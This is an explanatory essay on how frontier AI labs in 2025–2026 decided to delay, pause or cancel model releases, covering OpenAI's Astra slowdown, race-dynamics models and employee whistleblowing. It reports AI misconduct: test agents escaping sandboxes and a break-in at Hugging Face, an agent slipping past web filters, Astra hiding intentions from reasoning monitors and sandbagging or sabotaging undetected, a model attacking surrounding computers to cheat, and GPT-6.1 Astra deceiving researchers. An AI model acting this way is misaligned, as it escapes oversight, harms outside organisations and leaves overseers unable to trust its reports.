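Waiting makes most sense when a company cannot undo a release. In July 2025, about a week before the planned launch of OpenAI's first open-weight language model in years, Altman postponed it to run more safety tests. He stressed that OpenAI could not take the weights back once it had published them, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). He gave no new date, but OpenAI released the model 25 days later, on 5 August, as gpt-oss, in two sizes.

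Before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained a copy of the model further on biology and hacking to make it as dangerous as they could. They found that it still fell short of the company's "High" threshold. That April, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had run this kind of test only on older and weaker models.

Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. The Chinese company Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, the same week, and OpenAI may have wanted time to improve its own, though there is no public evidence that it did.

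### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the general public, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could repair their own software. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

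The public waited about two months for the model. Anthropic restricted it before strangers had a chance to misuse it, and the people who got it first had a good reason to want it. Anthropic gave up general sales during that time, although a company short of computing power might also have commercial reasons to serve a few large customers first.

### Astra

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

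The next day OpenAI announced the finding in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused some internal work on the model. Altman said OpenAI needed "a little longer to do this safely", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

OpenAI's own rules called for this. The *Preparedness Framework* requires strong safeguards during the development of a model at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI still deserves credit for keeping the promise, because the framework lets senior leaders reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The company also acted when it only suspected that Astra met the threshold, more than three weeks before it confirmed this.

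Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra delay may have been the first time a frontier lab publicly slowed a model's development because of its hacking ability. Four months earlier, Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos Preview, but OpenAI slowed development.

Whether OpenAI acted before or after harm depends on the model. Astra had not attacked anyone. But when OpenAI described the wider slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it gave the Hugging Face break-in as one of two main reasons. In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) asks whether the company acted too late, since its test agents had escaped at least three times in three weeks.

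OpenAI paused several kinds of work at different times, while much of its other work continued. Most of these pauses involved reinforcement learning, a kind of training that has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score.

| When in 2026 | What stopped | What went on | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in | Use of frontier models on research computers where they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet | Research without such tools | Job by job, after security checks |
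| Two weeks between the break-in and 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Smaller-scale work | After two weeks, under stricter controls |
| August | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Smaller training runs and evaluations | 28 August |
| From 7 August | Internal work on Astra that fell short of the new security rules | Astra work that met them, with safety research first in line for upgrades | In stages; some small experiments were still on hold on 1 September |
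| From 20 September | One training run, then all training, evaluation and tool use involving the most capable models | Work on less capable models, and product launches | 1 October |

The August slowdown did not interrupt ChatGPT or any other product that OpenAI announced, but the company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research." It estimated that its new monitoring system added about 20 percent to the computing used by the models it monitors. The company said it would not pass this cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

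Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, kept going. Days before OpenAI's announcement, it had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into other companies' systems during tests. With its rival still moving ahead and both labs preparing to sell shares to the public, OpenAI was giving up unusually valuable time.

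OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing its concern. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the delay was, because the company had not published a launch date. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also deactivated the unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI did not give ordinary users all of Astra's abilities. It gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work and planned to extend this access to more people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that the safeguards could slow or stop legitimate tasks for everyone else, including some unrelated to security.

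Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an experiment, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, that gave models very hard hacking tasks and the chance to try to cheat by attacking the surrounding computers. Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The delay can't explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI attributed it to several long-running projects, some of which changed the earliest stage of training.

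Astra was worse in one important respect. OpenAI's monitors rely on a model's written reasoning, and the company had spent part of the slowdown extending those monitors. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reports that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI still released the model because it rarely misbehaved unless testers asked it to. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the weakness, but the slowdown had not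 fixed it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the September pause

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). This decision is the strongest single piece of evidence in OpenAI's favour.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. No customer had used it, and nobody has reported that it harmed anyone.

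In 2024 OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version on the same date if GPT-4o had bad test results. In 2026 the company called off a launch entirely because of a bad result.

Cancelling was easier because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and customers could keep using it. The company was also under intense scrutiny over its security, so the decision is weak evidence of what it would have done a year earlier. Outsiders can't tell from a phrase like "didn't quite meet the bar" what standard the company applied or how far the model fell short.

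The September pause overlapped with this decision but had a different cause. On 20 September an agent in a training run was practising online research on a stored copy of the web, which was meant to keep it off the real internet. The agent found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot service, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

OpenAI stopped that run, then extended the pause to its most capable models. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October. The pause lasted at most eleven days, and OpenAI has since barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

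OpenAI kept launching products, releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the week after the incident and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. This was consistent with the pause, because a hole in the training network does not make a finished model more dangerous. But anyone who heard that OpenAI had "paused" might reasonably have thought that it had stopped releasing models.

In June, OpenAI staff had found agents moving through the network and let the test continue. This time a single agent reached a chatbot, with no reported damage, and the company stopped its most important work. One reason for the different response may be that OpenAI had a "safety case" for the run, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, so the company could see at once which assumption had failed. *Towards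 safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, argued that such documentation should be compulsory before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues.

Still, OpenAI learned this caution from incidents that harmed others. Wallstreetcn reports that the company has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity involving its agents.

### Is a dangerous model good advertising?

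When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. Withheld models have raised the same suspicion ever since, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling investors that the product is very powerful. In 2024 Scott Rosenberg, a technology editor at Axios, called the belief that AI is immensely powerful a "self-serving view" that puts developers at the centre of the universe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which quotes him, adds that the belief is probably true anyway.

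Outsiders can test this suspicion when the danger is hacking, because an attempt to break into a system either succeeds or fails. But hacking involves both finding flaws and exploiting them, so outsiders need to know which ability a company is claiming.

Defenders can often repair a flaw once they know about it, but attackers also need a way to exploit it. A model that is good at exploiting flaws is therefore dangerous, but giving it to defenders first helps them much only if it is also good at finding flaws.

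OpenAI has made its claims about Astra partly checkable. During one evaluation, the model found and used two previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers, who will know whether the flaws are real.

The advertising theory does not fit GPT-6.1 Astra well. A business might be impressed by a model that can break into anything, but it will not want to buy one that lies to the people supervising it. OpenAI could still gain a reputation for being careful, but it would have earned that reputation by acting carefully, so it would be odd to hold it against the company.

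If these decisions were publicity stunts, we would also expect them to cost the companies little. The GPT-2 decision fits, since OpenAI had no plan to sell the model. The 2026 cases are harder to judge. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes its pause as carrying a competitive cost, but the company has not published an estimate of lost sales. The extra computing for monitoring is a continuing expense that a company seeking only publicity could have avoided.

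Exaggerating a model's danger to impress investors is a kind of hype, but its direct effect is to delay the model's release.

### The case for releasing early

Supporters of iterative deployment think that holding a model back can itself be risky. Users do things that testers didn't think to check for. A lab that releases a fairly weak model discovers the resulting failures while they are small, and can correct them before it builds a stronger one. Gradual releases also give schools, banks and lawmakers time to adjust, which they would not have if a lab worked in secret for five years and then released everything at once.

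A lab can release a model in stages. When OpenAI announced its video generator, Sora, in February 2024, only red teamers and selected researchers and creators could use it. Srinivas Narayanan, a vice president of engineering, told Axios that this gradual approach was a key part of the company's values. OpenAI released Sora to the public that December.

The method also worked inside OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model built for very long tasks that misbehaved during limited use by staff. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover everything, so a lab also needs close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or withdraw a model.

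Open-weight models don't meet the last of these requirements. A developer can learn from its mistakes with one, but can apply those lessons only to the next model, because the faulty one stays in circulation. Altman's 2025 delay is therefore consistent with iterative deployment, even though it looks like an exception.

A lab also has to notice the failures. Some harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, build up over months and may never trigger an alert. Failures are even harder to notice when a model can keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. Astra's new ability to do this weakens the case for learning from its use.

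People must also be able to recover from the first serious failure. When GPT-2 wrote nonsense, nobody was hurt. A model that can attack well-protected systems by itself might do enormous damage the first time its safeguards fail, before anyone could learn from the failure. OpenAI's own framework reflects this by requiring stronger safeguards as a model becomes more capable.

Short gaps between releases give a lab less time to learn from each model's failures. Suppose a lab needs six weeks to notice a new kind of failure, understand it and retrain its models. With six months between releases, it can apply what it learned to the next model. If it releases a model every three weeks, two more will be out before it has finished learning from the first. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two related models about three weeks later, and it had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. It found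 the faults in GPT-6.1 through its own tests, before public use could have revealed them.

Iterative deployment protects people only from models that a lab releases. Even the most gradual release schedule would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because an unreleased prototype caused most of the damage.

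## Does the haste come from temperament, hype or competition?

The evidence points to competition as the main cause of haste at frontier labs, although competition can't explain why some labs are more careless than others. Outsiders can test each explanation. If developers hurry because they are careless, a lab run by more careful people should slow down. If hype is the cause, launches should follow publicity events and fundraising. If competition is the cause, careful people should hurry too, and they should ask for limits that also apply to their rivals.

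### Changing the people

Anthropic's founding comes closest to testing the first prediction. Its founders left OpenAI largely over safety, and they screened recruits for the same concern. Yet by 2026 Anthropic's chief executive was writing that the industry had to slow down. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher there, said he personally thought companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

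The test is imperfect because anyone who founds a frontier lab must be unusually confident of handling the danger. Anthropic's founders may therefore have been more worried than their former colleagues without being more cautious.

Altman was OpenAI's chief executive both in June 2026, when staff let the hacking test continue, and in September, when the company halted its most important training after a smaller incident. The Hugging Face break-in and the scrutiny that followed explain the change better than anyone's temperament does.

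But labs that face the same rivals behave differently. xAI released Grok 4 with no system card, while its competitors usually published one, even if late. Competition can't explain that difference, so the priorities of a lab's leaders probably matter too.

### Launch dates

In December 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said he had not issued one himself. On 6 February 2023, Google announced its chatbot Bard, a day before Microsoft presented its new version of Bing. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The public couldn't use Bard until late March, so the rush affected the announcement more than the release.

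OpenAI declared its "code red" on 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. Altman told staff in a memo to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said the code red had helped but was not the reason for releasing the model that week. Her account is believable because training a new frontier model takes longer than ten days, but the code red could still have brought the release date forward.

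OpenAI also launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Raine family alleges in its lawsuit that the timing was deliberate. OpenAI's leaders set the date before the tests for catastrophic risk began, but no public document shows that they chose it because of Google.

A few coincidences like this prove little, because labs launch things so often. If a lab has ten launches a year on random working days, and its rivals hold events on 20 of the year's 250 working days, at least one launch will fall on the same day as a rival's event in about 57 percent of years. Altman's remark in January 2025 that OpenAI would bring forward some releases in response to DeepSeek is much better evidence, because he gave the cause himself.

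The link to fundraising is weaker. OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model on 12 September 2024 and announced a $6.6 billion investment on 2 October. No public evidence shows that the investors' timetable determined the launch, though the model may well have impressed them.

In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares didn't produce the rush that this theory predicts. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic went public in November, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that it had recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks.

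Hype and competition are hard to separate here, because a lab that launches the day before a rival's event is both seeking attention and responding to the rival. Moving a finished model's launch by a few days for publicity does no harm, but it is harmful when a lab sets the date first and has to fit its tests into the time left.

### A model of the race

Competition can make careful teams take risks that none of them would take alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed this with a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI.

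Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

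Suppose there are two teams, µ and enmity are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start at complete safety, and each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which is worth about 0.01. It also takes on a 1 percent chance of disaster if it wins, but it wins only about half the time, so the expected loss is about 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting corners, and the other team reasons in the same way.

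As both teams lower their safety, winning becomes less valuable because it ends in disaster more often. They stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50 percent and a further cut would lose a team as much as it gained. Each team still wins half the time, but its chance of winning without a disaster has fallen from 50 to 25 percent. Both would have been better off if they had agreed not to cut corners.

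When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams, or zero if µ is at least en. If µ equals e, the chance rises from 50 percent with two teams to 80 percent with five. With five teams, each wins only one time in five, so its own lack of precautions rarely causes the disaster, but skipping precautions improves its chances of winning as much as before.

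These are the chances of disaster when µ is 1, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues give:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks to make up for it. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. With an enmity of 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, while one who is ahead by 1 chooses complete safety.

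When enmity is low, however, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, as the table shows. If capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can also reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking large risks.

The percentages aren't forecasts, since several of the model's assumptions fail in practice. Real labs run many races and can learn from a small failure before the next one. They disagree about how dangerous their systems are, whereas the teams in the model all know the exact risk. Those teams also have no regulator and can't make agreements. Safety doesn't always slow a lab down. A reader discussing the model in *AI arms race* suggested that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world, and OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra partly because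 it deceived people.

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 also fits the model poorly, because Anthropic kept going. Still, the model explains how a lab's staff can sincerely dislike the risks they are taking, and why they might want a rule that applies to everyone.

### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement about the risk can also cause haste, even if nobody wants to win. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who care only about the common good, any of whom can take some step alone. If each acts on their own judgement, the step will be taken more often than it should be, because one person who overestimates its value is enough.

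Suppose the release of a certain kind of model is truly worth −1, on a scale where anything above 0 does more good than harm. Each lab estimates the value, with an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and releases the model if its estimate is above 0. A single lab will wrongly release the model about 16 percent of the time. If there are five labs and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42 percent. So at least one will release the model about 58 percent of the time, even though each is as careful as the single lab was.

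*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

If all five labs acted on the average of their estimates, they would wrongly release the model only about 1 percent of the time. A lab can also correct for the curse by itself. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to the claim that the curse affects any group of agents, however rational. In this example, if each lab released the model only when its estimate was above about 0.8, the chance of a wrong release would fall back to 16 percent.

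People sometimes use the argument to stop others from acting, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone. The arithmetic partly supports that view. If the release were truly worth +1, a single lab would wrongly withhold it 16 percent of the time, but five independent labs would almost never all withhold it.

Something similar happened with early chatbots. Google held back LaMDA and Anthropic held back Claude, but OpenAI released ChatGPT, and within four months the other two had released chatbots too. People still disagree about whether releasing ChatGPT was a mistake, but OpenAI effectively made the decision for all three companies.

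The 58 percent is probably too high for real labs. Their staff read the same research and move between companies, so their errors overlap, and if they all made exactly the same error the chance would be 16 percent again. But the curse shows how temperament can matter even in an industry of mostly careful people, because the most optimistic lab decides when everyone starts.

### Clauses about competitors

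OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their safety frameworks to account for less careful rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would increase the danger regardless of what it did, so its safeguards could prevent less of the harm.

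That reasoning works fairly well for misuse, because a criminal who can get instructions for an attack from one model gains little from a second. The reasoning works badly for models that escape their developers' control, because a rival's runaway agent doesn't make OpenAI's any less harmful.

The clause also lets the least careful lab lower the standard for everyone. If a rival cut its safeguards by half, OpenAI could in principle weaken its own to only slightly better than the rival's. In August 2026, however, OpenAI tightened its security while Anthropic carried on.

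Anthropic went further in February 2026. It dropped the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop developing models if it could not control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. TIME reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

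This is close to how the leader behaves in the race model, where a team with a big enough lead can take precautions and still win. But a promise that applies only to the leader has no effect when several labs are roughly level, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

### Does Anthropic's caution feed the race?

Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), which he made public on 1 December, he argues that Anthropic's belief in its own good intentions has made the race worse.

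He writes that if Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, then keeping it ahead looks altruistic, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. This reasoning depends on distrusting the rivals, so Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them, especially of OpenAI. That distrust makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach. In the race model, Anthropic would be a team whose enmity rises because it believes it is the safe one.

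Zarkesh finds evidence for this in Anthropic's history. The company was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities. It then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to favour advancing towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also notes that Anthropic removed its promise to pause, and that it decided to stop offering business customers an arrangement under which it kept none of their data, then changed its mind.

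He calls Amodei deeply caring and gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for its recent sacrifices, including moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. He says he realized only after he left how far he had been reasoning towards a convenient conclusion.

Anthropic declined to comment, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026). The nearest thing to a reply is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay Amodei published the day before the letter became public. In it, he explains how Anthropic's "Race to the Top" gets other companies to copy its responsible practices. When a recruit joins because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

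Amodei concedes part of Zarkesh's case. He writes that the approach works best for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In Anthropic's defence, he says it has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that rivals race towards more powerful AI as well as better practices, because they copy both. He points out that Amodei also says a company can set an example from second place, which weakens the case for leading. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, but expects Anthropic's lead to be worth less than a month by the time the company would need to stop and work on safety.

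Zarkesh is most convincing about how people at Anthropic reason, which he saw for nearly two years. His claim that Anthropic "significantly accelerated" the race is much harder to establish, because nobody knows how fast other labs would have gone without it. Google and OpenAI were already competing before Anthropic sold anything.

Zarkesh wants Amodei and Altman to talk directly. He cites OpenAI's decision on 22 November to publish its models' "perplexity losses" as a sign that trust is possible. These losses measure how well a model predicts text, and labs normally guard them closely. He calls the decision "a true olive branch", though he suspects that a limit based on this measure might also suit OpenAI commercially. In the race model, such openness is risky by itself, because rivals learn how close they are. But labs can't check that everyone is keeping an agreement unless they share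 some such information.

### Amodei's essays and the charge of "regulatory capture"

Amodei had called for common limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons for slowing down. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He also took the Hugging Face break-in as a sign that a more capable group of agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

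Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. He noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, so labs that want to slow down together can't simply agree to do so.

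Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently by themselves, so he thought researchers could have learned little from the extra time.

The other labs' leaders responded the same day. Berkowitz reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Musk had signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause, but had not joined the industry's more recent calls to slow down. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary agreement at the White House.

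Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlined possible legislation. It would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the labs, and would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. It would also let the government block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen report that on the same day, Altman and Brockman called for labs to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold of intelligence. They add that no new law had passed in the eleven weeks since the first essay.

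David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which powerful companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of complying, but that the plan would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. In the summer he had similarly complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

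Sacks is right that fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. A $5 million audit is trivial for a company that earns billions but ruinous for a start-up that has raised $10 million. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

Other parts of the proposal don't fit his accusation well. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would normally ask for the opposite.

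In September Sacks had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposals were just a bid for regulatory capture. Anthropic's six-week training delay partly meets that challenge, but it is a much smaller sacrifice if rivals are months behind than if they are level.

Sacks and others also object that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over authoritarian states, and that if they slow down more, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

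## Can employees who see a danger report it or stop a release?

Employees of frontier labs can report a danger in several ways, though some have lost their jobs soon after doing so. Hardly any employees can stop a release. The rest have to persuade someone who can, and if that fails, they need legal protection to take the warning outside the company.

### Where a warning can die

Suppose that a week before launch, a tester finds that a model can get around one of its safeguards. The tester's manager may think the problem is already known. If the manager reports the problem, the safety team has to reproduce the result and may not have time. The release committee then reads a summary in which this finding is one line among dozens. The chief executive can read the same line and accept the risk, and the board may never see it. A regulator may find that the company has broken no law. A journalist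 may want documents that the tester has promised to keep secret.

At OpenAI, warnings have stopped at several of these points. News of the agents' message board in May 2026 apparently never got beyond the staff who saw it. The two employees who complained about poor monitoring took their complaint to top executives, but without success.

In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve releases of their most powerful models. According to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Hagey writes that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test only because an employee stopped one of them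 in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision to launch. The company's leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without its advice, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so a worried tester could check whether a finding reached the group. Employees can also report a suspected breach of the framework, but the framework does not require OpenAI to delay a launch during an investigation.

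OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, can overrule the chief executive. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay. He added that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony, which is the best evidence that anyone outside OpenAI's management has delayed a release. The public doesn't know which models Kolter meant or what was wrong with them.

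The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. Everyone on the non-profit board that oversees OpenAI, apart from Kolter, also sat on the company's board. A committee like this depends on managers to report problems, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this one had heard about the earlier escapes before the Hugging Face break-in.

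Even a clear legal power can be hard for a board to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The dispute wasn't about a particular release, but it could make other directors hesitate to overrule a chief executive.

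OpenAI has since added more points at which it can stop a model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. The reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and Kolter's committee oversees them. The reviews give staff an earlier chance to object, but they don't give a veto to anyone below the top of the company.

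OpenAI also wants to base such decisions on safety cases, the evidence-based arguments described earlier. In September it called them an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. Safety cases could still help an employee with a concern. The testers who felt that the flattering version of GPT-4o was slightly off had no written assumption to challenge, and showing that one assumption is false is easier than convincing executives that a model seems unsafe.

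OpenAI has built a central control for research models that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞 reports that when an agent reached the internet on 20 September, monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It is unclear how much of that time was spent deciding. The new control will save little time if the person on duty has to find an executive before using it.

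Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to choose most of the company's directors. Kaplan became the officer in October 2024. Staff can report breaches to the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer go to the board. Anthropic has restricted one model and delayed the training of another, but neither case shows that a more junior employee could have forced the decision.

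Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability can't be generally released until the responsible internal council finds its safety case adequate. Google has not publicly identified a launch that a council blocked. That could mean the councils approve everything, or that teams fix problems before seeking approval.

### Agreements that kept former staff quiet

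Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign with nearly $2 million at risk.

The news site Vox revealed the practice on 17 May and later published the documents. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity, though his signature was on company papers that allowed it. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's vested equity and never would. It released most former staff from their promise.

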